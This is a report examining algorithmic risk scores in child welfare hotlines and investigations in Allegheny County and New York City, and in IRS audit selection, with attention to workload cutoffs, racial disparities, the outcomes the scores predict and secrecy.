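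Even for open cases, the U shape is uncertain. The manuscript's rounded estimates put the lowest rate of departures at about 2,130 open cases, which is about the highest number in the data, so departures would mostly have become rarer as work increased. But rounding alone could mean the low point is really as low as 1,830, near the middle of the data, so the published figures are too imprecise to confirm or rule out a U shape. The evidence that screen-ins fell under heavy load is stronger.

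The data also don't prove that workload caused the decisions. A publicity campaign could bring in many calls about milder problems, which supervisors would have good reason to screen out. In the draft, the researchers repeated the analysis using the number of scheduled screeners, which is unlikely to affect what callers report, and got similar results. They were still investigating whether workload was the cause.

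They consider the adjustment useful because it keeps the workload sustainable, though their evidence for this is modest. A 10% increase in active investigations was associated with investigations lasting about 0.8% longer, which was statistically significant only at the 10% level. The adjustment also means that two families with the same score and similar allegations could be treated differently because of the month in which someone called. U.S. Bank also tied its alert caps to staffing, but nobody there looked at the customers below the cap, while an Allegheny supervisor who closes a report at a busy time at least knows what it alleges.

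The later manuscript suggests showing screeners the current workload, or ranking each new report against the reports and cases already in the system. The second option would make the hotline more like a ranked queue.

### What happened to the reports that staff closed

Investigators never see the score, so their findings provide a fairly independent check on the reports that staff screened in. Reports that staff screened out are harder to check, because the county may not learn that it wrongly closed one unless someone calls again.

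The county's evaluation of the first version therefore counted how many screened-out children were reported again within two months. It compared about 31,000 children from before the tool with 34,000 from after it. The rate did not improve overall, and it rose slightly for children aged four to six. The likely reason is a separate policy change the county made when it introduced the tool. The county had required a home visit before the screening decision for households with a child under seven, and it narrowed this rule to households with a child under four.

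Another rule covers families below the cutoff. If a family has had four or more reports in two years and the county has investigated none of them, staff must visit the home before deciding. This resembles queueing rules that raise a case's priority the longer it waits. The evaluation found that staff used the rule very rarely, and it can't help a child who is reported only once.

Rittenhouse and colleagues used a more serious sign of a missed case, which was a child entering foster care within six months after the county screened out a report about them. They also counted investigations that may have been unnecessary. Their results, restated per 1,000 general reports, are as follows.

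| Outcome per 1,000 reports | White children, before | White children, after | Black children, before | Black children, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, child removed within six months | 15.0 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Screened in, no child removed within six months | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Screened in, no allegation substantiated | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

Both kinds of error became less common for both groups. But missed cases fell by 22% for white children and by only 11% for Black children, who were still more than twice as likely to be among them. For unnecessary investigations, the researchers could use abuse reports as a comparison, because the county must always investigate them. Unnecessary investigations of abuse reports had become more common. No such comparison is possible for missed cases, because the county never screens out an abuse report, so other changes since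 2016 could explain part of the improvement.

### Racial gaps before and after the tool

About half of the general reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of the county's population is Black. Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 of these reports from January 2010 to September 2019. They compared the gap between Black and white children's screening rates before and after the county began using the tool, assuming the gap would otherwise have stayed the same.

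Before the tool, supervisors were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with similar characteristics and the same score, the gap was 6.4 points and fell by 3.1, or 48%. The reduction was largest, at 6 points or 65%, for scores of 18 to 20. Across all reports, the gap fell sharply in 2016 and then partly reopened, but the reduction lasted for the highest scores. This suggests that the preset caused much of the reduction.

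The gap in removals from home within three months also narrowed, by 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. For this estimate, the researchers used abuse reports as a comparison group because the score never affected whether the county investigated them. This result is less certain than the screening result because it was significant only at the 10% level. The department's 2024 summary, which drew on an earlier draft, gave larger reductions of 83% in the screening gap among the highest-risk reports and 73% in the removal gap among investigated reports.

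Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, were on the team the county chose to build the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Their involvement makes separate evaluations more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, evaluated the later model by comparing about 20,000 children from the period after October 2019 with about 31,000 from before the county had any tool. The chance of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, almost entirely because of reports under the high-risk protocol. Removals within 180 days fell by 2.7 points after a screened-in general report and by 1.5 points after an abuse report.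 Racial differences generally narrowed, though some widened. The county had changed other policies in the meantime, and the pandemic began during the study, so the researchers could not fully separate the tool's effects from the effects of these changes.

### Trials in other counties

A randomised trial avoids much of this difficulty because reports are randomly selected to get a score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county that the department's summary identifies as Larimer. Teams of about five social workers discuss each report and screen in about 30%. In the trial, they could consult a score similar to Allegheny's for a random set of families. No score came with a preset decision, and using the scores was voluntary.

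Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The teams made better use of the same capacity without investigating more of the children with high scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score helped them spend less effort searching the family's history and pay more attention to what was new in the allegation. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if high scores had made an investigation compulsory, and found that the teams' own decisions probably worked better.

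The trial found smaller gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but the reductions were not statistically significant. Only 4% of the children in the sample were Black. Teams with access to the tool investigated low-scoring Black children much less often than teams without it, which brought the investigation rate for these children close to that for other low-scoring children.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation in Northampton County, covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who received a score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. The fall in reports is better evidence of benefit than the increase in foster care,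 which is good only if those children were in danger. But the fall may be partly a direct result of the placements, because nobody can report a parent for mistreating a child at home while the child is living elsewhere.

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used a software limitation in a county in the western United States that let screening teams see a score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk reports but had no effect on investigations of higher-risk ones, and its effect shrank over time.

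| Place | How staff saw the score | Effect at high scores | Effect at low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Number, with preset answers at both ends | More investigations | Fewer investigations |
| Larimer County | Number, to consult if they wished | No increase in investigations | Fewer investigations of Black children |
| Western US county | Score in morning sessions only | No effect on investigations | Fewer investigations |
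| Northampton County | Score alongside the case records | More foster care and services | Little change |

The first three rows suggest that high-scoring families were investigated more often only when the score came with a preset answer. Northampton fits this pattern less well, but its result concerns foster care and services, not the decision to open an investigation.

Transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, help explain why a risk score alone may change so little. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that workers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When workers disagreed with a score, they said that the model put too much weight on a family's past and lacked context. They didn't object in principle to using a score, but they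 rarely changed a decision to match it.

If Allegheny's screeners behave the same way, the score has little influence on reports with mid-range scores, and the cutoff for those depends on staff judgement and workload. For very high and very low scores, which workers do heed, the county has replaced the number with a preset decision.

### The dispute over removal and race

The ACLU's audit of the tool, *The Devil is in the Details*, examines how a model's design choices can act as policy decisions. A clear example is the choice to predict removal from home, which measures harm only indirectly because caseworkers and a judge decide whether to remove a child. An abused child may stay at home because nobody discovers the abuse, and a court may remove a child who would have been safe. If officials used to remove Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, a model trained on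 those removals could reproduce that pattern without using race, because other records it uses differ by race.

The county doesn't consistently distinguish harm from court-ordered removal when it describes the score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the department's research summary describes it as the probability of court-ordered removal.

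The argument for predicting removal is that agencies have few better records. Grimon and Mills say the designers of the Larimer tool chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own data. Their trial provides the best available answer to the critics. It found that the score helped predict later harm, using hospital records, which don't depend on a caseworker's decision to remove a child. But Larimer County has few Black families, so the trial can't rule out that Allegheny's model overstates the risk to Black children.

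The county also argues that the alternatives are worse. The department's summary cites a California comparison of a similar model with a widely used checklist that caseworkers fill in. Of the 7% of children the model rated at highest risk, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group chosen by the checklist. These figures support the county's argument only if foster care is the right outcome to predict, which the critics dispute. The comparison also found substantiated allegations of abuse for 33.0% of the model's group and 12.8% of the checklist's. This is better evidence, though substantiation is also a caseworker's decision.

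Critics also object that the tool flags Black children disproportionately. An Associated Press investigation raised concerns about the tool's reliability and said it could entrench racial disparities. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) stresses that a wrong flag can lead to an investigation, and perhaps to a child being placed in foster care and a long fight to get the child back.

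The department replies that racial gaps narrowed after it introduced the tool, that supervisors can override any preset, and that the investigators and caseworkers who may recommend removal never see the score. It also cites an independent ethical analysis that found the tool appropriate, mainly because the tool was more accurate than earlier practice. The department noted that nobody had shown the evidence on racial gaps to the parents, lawyers and social workers who criticised such models in discussion groups.

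Much of this disagreement comes from different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared actual decisions in Allegheny with a hypothetical system that followed the score alone, and found that workers' involvement made the results more equal. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared people who had the score with people who didn't, and found smaller gaps with it. These findings can both be true, because the score alone could treat Black families worse than staff do, while staff with the score treat them more equally than before. Rittenhouse and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to the county's current policy, since the county has never let the score decide alone. The comparison with the score alone matters more if the county widens the protocols or if busy supervisors stop overriding them.

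A racial gap remains even on the comparison the county prefers. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated that supervisors screened in Black children more often than white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, by about 9 to 10 percentage points before the county introduced the tool and 6 to 7 points afterwards. The estimate uses later foster care placement as its sign of maltreatment, so any racial bias in those placements would also distort the estimate.

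## New York City: a model selects investigations for a second review

In Allegheny County, the score helps hotline staff decide whether to investigate a family. New York City's child welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), uses a model after an investigation is open to determine whether a separate team will check the investigators' work. Neither the team nor the investigators see the score.

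### How ACS selects cases

The Administration for Children's Services (ACS) carries out about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit can review about 3,000, or 6%. Since May 2018, a model has scored every active investigation around its tenth day. It estimates each child's risk of future severe harm and gives the investigation the score of the child at highest risk. The unit reviews the investigations with the highest scores, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), a yearly disclosure that city law requires.

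Staffing sets a fixed cap on the number of reviews. New York City's disclosure for 2021 reported about 3,000 a year. Internal documents used in The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* give a figure of 200 or 300 a month, which is 2,400 to 3,600 a year.

Reviewers look for gaps in the required documentation or casework. If they find any, they speak to the field office running the investigation and check that staff have fixed them. By default, an investigation below the cutoff continues under its caseworker. This means a person examines every family's case, whereas no one examines a report that expires at Meta. But the ranking determines whether anyone outside the field office checks the caseworker's work.

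### What the model predicts

The city defines severe harm as a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The Markup describes the score as the chance that a child will be "severely injured" at home. The city's definition is broader in that it includes sexual abuse and doesn't require a severe injury. But it counts only abuse that someone reports and investigators substantiate, and it excludes neglect, even when a child nearly dies.

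Accounts of the training data also differ. The Markup reports that the model used 279 variables and learned from cases in 2013 and 2014. *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* (Weiner and Chor, 2019) describes an early version trained on cases from the same years. The city's disclosures for 2023 and 2024 list a training period of April 2014 to April 2016. The accounts may describe different versions. Even if the later dates are correct, the model was ranking families at the end of 2024 by patterns in investigations that had closed more than eight years earlier.

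ACS retrained the model in 2025 on about 815,000 observations from 2012 to 2022, partly because its policies and practices had changed. It also began scoring cases in CARES, a separate track that handles a growing share of child protection cases. If CARES cases count toward the same 3,000 reviews, they will displace some investigations that would previously have been selected.

### What hiding the score achieves

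ACS avoids swaying reviewers and investigators by hiding the score from them. A reviewer who saw a very high score might keep looking until something seemed wrong, and an investigator might treat the parents with more suspicion. In Allegheny, some screeners felt pressure to follow the score they saw.

The protection is incomplete because a reviewer who knows how the unit gets its cases can infer that every family on the list scored near the top, although not which family scored highest. Field office staff who hear from the unit could infer the same.

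Hiding the score also doesn't change the model's influence over which cases the unit reviews. A reviewer can conclude that a selected investigation was sound, but can't replace it with a more worrying one from the other 47,000. The city's disclosure mentions no other way for a case to reach the unit.

Withholding the score from reviewers may make errors in the ranking harder to notice. Allegheny's staff could doubt a miscalculated score because they saw it alongside the family's records. At ACS, a miscalculation would send reviewers the wrong cases without giving them a score to question. They might notice that their cases seemed milder than usual, but they wouldn't see the serious cases that had dropped out.

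ACS has also hidden a model's role from caseworkers. In May 2023, it began using an "Un-Involvement Model" to identify low-risk investigations that it might close before the usual 60 days. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2024), only deputy directors could see the model's recommendations. They discussed each one with the caseworker, who made the decision without knowing that the recommendation came from a model. ACS said the aim was to avoid bias, but caseworkers may be more inclined to follow a recommendation they hear from a senior manager than one they know software produced. The office's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) does not list the tool.

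### Why most selected cases don't end in severe harm

In the data for the early version, 5.7% of children had a substantiated allegation of severe harm within two years. Weiner and Chor report that a threshold flagging roughly the top 15% of children caught half of these cases and wrongly flagged 12% of the other children. The table applies those rates to 50,000 investigations as if each involved one child.

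| | Later severe harm | No later severe harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 5,658 | 7,083 |
| Not flagged | 1,425 | 41,492 | 42,917 |
| All investigations | 2,850 | 47,150 | 50,000 |

Only about 20% of the flagged cases end in severe harm, so wrongly flagged children outnumber correctly flagged ones by about four to one. This happens even though the model flags only a small share of the children who do not go on to suffer severe harm, because that group is so large.

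The unit reviews only the 3,000 highest-scoring of the 7,083 cases, so its precision should be higher than the larger group's 20%. But only 1,425 cases in the larger group ended in severe harm, so precision can't exceed 1,425 ÷ 3,000, or 47.5%. On these figures, most selected cases would not end in severe harm, and at least half of all cases that did end in severe harm would fall below the cutoff.

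ACS reached a similar conclusion in an internal audit that The Markup obtained, acknowledging that the model's predictions of severe harm "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". The model still does at least three times as well as random selection, which would have a precision of 5.7%. But an ACS official overstated the model's reach when he told The Imprint, a child welfare news outlet, that it "steers us to a very high percentage of these children". That could be true only if the unit reviewed many more cases.

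### The criteria that the model replaced

Before it used the model, ACS chose cases for review by criteria such as whether the child was under one or a caretaker had abused drugs or alcohol. The audit found that the model was better than these criteria at identifying which past cases had ended in harm.

The old criteria also limited which investigations got a second review. A six-year-old with sober parents could be in serious danger and meet neither criterion. Abandoning the model would therefore not give the other 47,000 investigations a second review, and on the audit's evidence it would leave out more of the most dangerous cases. But the old criteria were easier to challenge, because a parent or lawyer could understand a rule about infants and argue with it, which is much harder with a model that uses 279 variables.

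The audit tested how well the model predicts harm, but the unit's job is to find faults in investigations. Caseworkers may already take the most care with the most alarming families. Suppose they miss an important step in 5% of the highest-scoring investigations and 20% of average ones, and that the risk of severe harm is 30% in the first group and 5% in the second. Then 3,000 reviews would find:

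highest-scoring: 3,000 × 5% × 30% = 45 cases with both a missed step and later harm

average: 3,000 × 20% × 5% = 30 cases

In this invented example, reviewing the highest-scoring cases is still better, but by a factor of 1.5 rather than the factor of six based on the risks alone. If the quality of casework differed more, reviewing average cases would be better.

If ACS reviews only top-ranked cases, it can't tell how close it is to that point, because it records casework faults only for those cases, a problem known as selective labels. It could get a rough estimate by using 100 of the 3,000 reviews on randomly chosen investigations below the cutoff. The city's disclosure doesn't mention any such testing. ACS has better data on later abuse, since someone can report a child again whether or not the unit reviewed the case. It could use those reports to calculate how many later abuse cases had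 ranked below the cutoff.

### The effect of a review

If the unit selects a family, a senior specialist may hold an "action meeting" with the investigators and direct them to take steps they might otherwise have skipped. These can include more interviews with relatives and other people who know the family, referrals to services, and consultations with the agency's lawyers or clinical experts. The Markup also reports home visits and calls to teachers.

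One of these steps might uncover abuse that the caseworker missed, and a child in danger whose case isn't selected loses that chance. Each step also prolongs a frightening process for parents who have done nothing wrong, and investigators can report what they learn to a family court judge.

ACS spokesperson Marisa Kaufman told The Markup that the agency had not studied how the second review affects the outcome of a case, including whether a child is removed from home. She said it wasn't feasible to design an experiment to test this. She also said that few cases end in removal and that staff, not a machine, decide what to do.

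Her feasibility argument is unconvincing. Counties in Colorado and Pennsylvania have run randomised trials of child welfare scores, as described earlier. ACS could keep reviewing the highest-ranked cases and draw lots only among those near the cutoff, where a small difference in score now decides who gets a review. This wouldn't reduce the number of reviews, and most investigations already go without one.

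ACS could also learn about the review's effect without an experiment, by comparing past cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it. The two groups should be similar except for the review. Detecting a small effect would take several years of cases, but the tool has been in use since 2018.

The model's new training data run to 2022, so they include families that the unit had already reviewed. If the reviews prevented abuse, those families will look safer in the data than they would have been without help. The families will look more dangerous if the reviews led to closer monitoring that uncovered more abuse. ACS can't correct for either bias without knowing the effect of its reviews.

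### Race and neighbourhood

The version Weiner and Chor described used the child's race as a predictor. According to later documents that The Markup obtained, the model doesn't use race explicitly but does use "variables that may act as partial proxies for race", such as the family's borough and community district. It also uses the number of calls about a child and the length of those calls in minutes.

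Black families are reported to ACS at seven times the rate of white families, so they are more likely to have a record that raises their score. That record can include reports that proved unfounded. Jasmine Mitchell, a mother in Brooklyn, told The Markup that ACS had investigated her twice and found nothing. She blamed an ex-boyfriend for one report and a business partner for the other.

As with removals in Allegheny, the outcome itself may be biased, because it depends on whether ACS staff substantiate an allegation. The Bronx Defenders (2025), a public defence organisation, cites a racial equity audit that ACS commissioned in 2020, in which employees said the agency gave "preferential treatment to white parents".

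Some critics also argue that such models mistake poverty for neglect. Richard Wexler of the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform told Defector that a family wrongly accused of neglect because it is poor will probably still be poor a year later, and so face the same accusation again. This objection applies less to ACS's model than to many others, because a later finding of neglect doesn't count as severe harm. But poverty can still affect the score, since the variables Defector lists include the state of the home, the family's "financial resource management" and whether a parent can meet a child's basic needs.

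Kaufman acknowledged that "no predictive tool is entirely free from bias". She said that ACS combines current and past data to avoid relying on "historical patterns", and that its audits check whether the model performs similarly for every racial group and makes similar predictions for children with similar histories. These measures are sensible but can't settle the dispute. Newer data can carry the same bias if ACS's practices haven't changed. The model's predictions can also match staff findings equally well for every group even when those findings are biased. And children in equal danger may have different histories because neighbours, schools and police report some families more often.

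ACS could publish the racial make-up of the 3,000 selected families alongside that of all 50,000. This would show whether the model widens or narrows the racial gap that already exists among the families ACS investigates.

### Secrecy

ACS doesn't tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers when the model has selected a case. EFF objects that this makes the extra scrutiny hard to challenge. Washington (2025), in *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, interviewed 13 Black parents and found that only two knew ACS used algorithms. Some had signed medical release forms under pressure, without knowing that their health information could go into a risk score.

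ACS responds that the tool only prioritises cases for staff to review. This is a fair distinction, since selection alone can't remove a child. But selection can lead investigators to gather evidence they would not otherwise have, and a parent's lawyer may have to answer that evidence in court without knowing why the investigators looked for it.

Keeping selections from caseworkers has a purpose, and telling a family during an investigation would probably reveal the selection to its caseworker. But that purpose doesn't justify withholding the selection from the family after the case closes, or leaving the list of variables out of the city's disclosures. The public learned of the 279 variables through a records request by The Markup. *Calculating the Souls of Black Folk* (2021) reports that an earlier request, from December 2019, showed how strongly ACS resisted inspection. According to VICE,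 a 2023 report by the state comptroller named the ACS model and found that the city had no effective framework for governing AI.

EFF overstates some of its criticism. The city had already published the number of observations used to train and test the model when EFF wrote in 2025 that it was unclear how many cases ACS had analysed.

### Los Angeles County and developments in 2026

Los Angeles County began piloting a risk model for open investigations in 2021. The county's child welfare department designed it to help supervisors manage the investigations they already oversee (Los Angeles County DCFS, 2022), whereas in New York a selected case goes to a separate unit. A Los Angeles supervisor remains responsible for cases the model doesn't highlight and can still decide that one needs attention, which a New York reviewer can't do for a case below the cutoff. Los Angeles County later reported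 no increase in racial bias during the pilot and made the tool permanent.

FREOPP (2026), a think tank that supports such models, associates the Los Angeles tool with a 23% fall in child deaths and near-deaths and a fall of about 20% in repeat reports. But in the web version of the same paper, FREOPP attributes both figures to Allegheny County. Until it resolves this discrepancy, the figures are not good evidence for either county's tool.

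ACS now ranks families as well as investigations. New York City's March 2026 disclosure includes a model, first used in February 2025, that ranks families receiving preventive services so that managers can send specialists to some of their planning meetings. Another model ranks families by their risk of homelessness to help the agency allocate 100 housing vouchers. Erin Dalton, the city's current head of social services, previously ran the Allegheny department that introduced the hotline score. In May 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced $6 million to expand states' use of technology in child welfare, including predictive analytics.

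## Tax audits and benefit checks: what the ranking predicts and who is picked

New York's child welfare agency uses its model to select among families it is already investigating. In tax audits and benefit checks, problems usually start when a household is selected, because selection can delay money the household needs before anyone has found a mistake. The people above the cutoff therefore need as much attention here as those below it. Who they are depends heavily on what the organisation sets its model to predict.

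### How few returns the IRS can audit

By September 2025, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had examined 0.36% of the individual returns filed for tax years 2015 to 2023, according to Big Ideas for Small Business. But the rate for tax year 2021 was 6.6% among people who reported $10 million or more, according to Accounting Today, which also reports that the IRS closed 497,621 audits of all kinds in fiscal year 2025.

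The IRS's capacity to audit has since shrunk. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* cites a finding by the Treasury's inspector general for tax that the agency had lost about 36% of its staff in examinations and related work. The IRS started 30% fewer audits of individual returns than the year before, and audit revenue fell from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* reports that audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more fell even more steeply, from 6,786 in fiscal 2025 to 2,264 the following year.

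By default, a return that nobody audits stands as filed, but it has usually passed some automatic checks first. IRS software corrects arithmetic, compares returns with employers' reports and screens for identity theft, so many of the most obvious errors never need an audit.

Low-income workers face a large share of audits because of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which pays them a refund if the credit exceeds the tax they owe. In recent years, at least 40% of individual audits have been of returns that claim it. For tax year 2014, the IRS conducted 94% of its audits of claimants by mail, and it began about two-thirds of them before paying the refund. In such cases, the IRS holds the refund until the audit ends. A claimant who doesn't answer the letter generally loses the credit, even if they were entitled to it.

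Software selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns through a programme called the Dependent Database, and no examiner reviewed the selections before the audits began. In some other programmes, examiners look through the top-ranked returns and decide which issues to pursue. An examiner who receives a Dependent Database case can clear the taxpayer, but only after the IRS has sent the audit letter and, often, stopped the refund.

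### How researchers estimated the racial gap

These figures on the credit come from Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, who studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,627 ordinary audits. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. Their method, a use of Bayes' rule, amounts to:

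odds of being Black = overall odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio compares how common the name or neighbourhood is among Black people with how common it is among everyone else. Suppose a person's first name is three times as common among Black people, their surname twice as common and their neighbourhood four times as common. About 12.2% of the population is Black, so the odds that a person is Black are 0.139 before considering these clues. Multiplying by 24 (3 × 2 × 4) raises the odds to 3.3, or a probability of 77%. The formula assumes that the three clues are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't quite true.

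Elzayn and colleagues then calculated the gap in two ways. The first was a weighted average, which counts a taxpayer with a 77% probability of being Black as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. This understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other people with the same names and neighbourhoods. For the second, they fitted a straight line to the audit rates and compared its height at probabilities of 0% and 100%. This overstates the gap if people of any race with typically Black names and neighbourhoods face more audits. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, which records race, and found both patterns, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

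By the weighted average, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a ratio of 2.9. The straight-line estimate of the ratio is 4.7. Elzayn and colleagues found comparable gaps in 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018, and also when they estimated race from neighbourhood alone.

Part of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits claimants more than most other people. But even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Among unmarried men who claimed dependants, the audit rate was more than four percentage points higher for Black men. The IRS also audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. Since the software selected most of these returns without using race, the researchers examined what it was designed to find.

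### Four returns and two audits

Suppose the IRS can audit two of four people who claim the EITC. Underreported tax here includes any credits they wrongly claimed.

| Return | Chance of an error | Tax underreported if wrong | Overclaimed credits if wrong | Expected tax underreported | Expected overclaimed credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop worker with no children | 90% | $400 | $400 | $360 | $360 |
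| Father who claims two children | 70% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Builder with his own business | 50% | $12,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Consultant who hides most of her income | 30% | $30,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 | $300 |

If the IRS ranks returns by the chance of an error, it audits the shop worker and the father, and can expect to find 1.6 errors but only $3,860. If it ranks them by expected overclaimed credits, it audits the father and the builder. If it ranks them by all the tax it expects to recover, it audits the builder and the consultant, and can expect to find $15,000 but only 0.8 errors. The model's estimates are the same in all three rankings, which differ only in the quantity used to sort the returns.

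*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) studies how predicting the size of an error, rather than the chance of one, affects which income groups are selected. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that this choice drove the racial gap in audit rates among EITC claimants. The gap depended instead on whether the ranking counted all underreported tax or only overclaimed credits.

To test this, they used returns from random audits, for which they already knew the errors. They ranked the EITC returns by different targets and simulated audits of the top 1.45%, the actual audit rate for claimants. For each target, they tried a perfect ranking, based on those errors, and a realistic one, based on a model's predictions.

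| Ranking of EITC returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All underreported tax, known | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing what the ranking predicts reverses the gap. Most large credit errors involve children, because the size of the credit depends on them. Black claimants claim a child who doesn't qualify on about 27% of returns, compared with 16% for others. One likely reason is that the rules don't let people claim an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support that child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. The largest amounts of underreported tax come from business owners who hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the credit,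 and few of them are Black.

The table also suggests a second cause. If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits, the gap would be about 1.1 percentage points, but the actual gap was almost 2. Elzayn and colleagues found that prediction errors differed by race. For example, the birth records the IRS uses to check family ties more often lack the father's details when a Black taxpayer claims the child. The child's actual father could then appear ineligible to claim the child.

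The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential, so the evidence about what they are meant to find is partly indirect, though strong. Government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits, and a simulated ranking with that aim produces nearly the same gap as the IRS's own selection.

The IRS had reasons to put overclaimed credits ahead of other underreporting. About a quarter of EITC payments are improper, and the government lists the credit as a high-priority programme for reducing such payments. The high audit rate dates from a 1997 political deal to preserve the credit's funding. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress doesn't require the IRS to set its priorities this way.

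### What a different target would cost

Real audits differ in cost, unlike those in the four-return example. According to Elzayn and colleagues, examiners' time costs an average of $369.70 for an EITC return with substantial business income and $23.09 for any other EITC return. Ranking by predicted total underreporting would raise the share of business returns among audited claimants from 3% to 93%, which would raise the average cost of an audit from about $33 to about $345.

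The average amount found would also rise, from about $6,000 to about $10,200. Spending an extra $312 per audit to find an extra $4,200 is worthwhile if the IRS receives the extra funding. On an unchanged budget, it could do only about a tenth as many of these audits, and each would have to find about $61,000 to match the total from the credit-focused ranking. The highest-ranked returns would yield more than $10,200 each, but probably not six times as much. This makes the credit-focused ranking hard to give up for an agency that has just lost a third of its examination staff.

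But these costs include only examiners' time. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) used the agency's detailed internal accounts to compare audits across all taxpayers. An additional dollar spent auditing people above the 90th income percentile brought in more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. Cheap audits of poor households may thus be a worse use of money than their cost suggests, and the IRS could look for savings outside the EITC population.

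Elzayn and colleagues suggest making business audits cheaper by doing more of them by mail. In September 2023, the IRS commissioner wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency planned to study this and would substantially reduce its mail audits focused on refundable credits. *The IRS Finally Acknowledged that Racial Disparities in Taxpayer Audit Rates*, an opinion article republished by Brown Watch, says that the agency accepted that the disparity existed and committed to re-evaluating its causes. Its author also wanted the IRS to publish its selection algorithms. While these remain confidential, outsiders can't easily check whether the target has changed. Fewer credit audits would narrow the overall gap but wouldn't necessarily change which claimants the software picks.

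### Random audits

Elzayn and colleagues could compare these rankings only because the IRS also audits some people at random. Its National Research Program selects about 15,000 returns a year. The program groups taxpayers by income and credits claimed, then samples randomly within each group, taking more from some groups than others. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, while an ordinary audit covers a few issues.

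The sample shows how much the ordinary audits miss. If 500 random audits in a group of one million returns find an average of $300 in underreported tax, the whole group has underreported about $300 million. If ordinary audits recovered $20 million of that, they missed about $280 million. Adding up such estimates for every group gives the "tax gap", the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) cite a tax gap of $441 billion in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*.

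The IRS also trains one of its main scores, the Discriminant Function, on these random audits rather than on the results of audits the score selected. This helps the agency avoid the problem with the card fraud model, which learned only from investigated payments.

Even random audits that check a return line by line can miss well-hidden income, mainly among the richest taxpayers. The agency adjusts its tax gap estimate for this, but a model trained on the audits may still underestimate sophisticated evasion.

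Random audits also take far more of an examiner's time than a letter about a credit, and that time could go to returns that look more suspicious. They burden some people who have done nothing wrong and must document every line of their return. For such reasons, the IRS has come under pressure to shrink the programme, and the number of random audits had been falling before 2022. In 2014, they made up about 2% of all audits. Spending that share on them seems worthwhile, because they are the only reliable measure of what the other 98% miss, particularly when staff cuts push more returns below the cutoff.

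### One sample for revenue and measurement

Henderson and colleagues, who included IRS researchers, asked whether the same audits could both bring in revenue and measure the tax gap. Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted underreporting brings in revenue but makes estimates of the tax gap unreliable, because those returns don't represent the rest.

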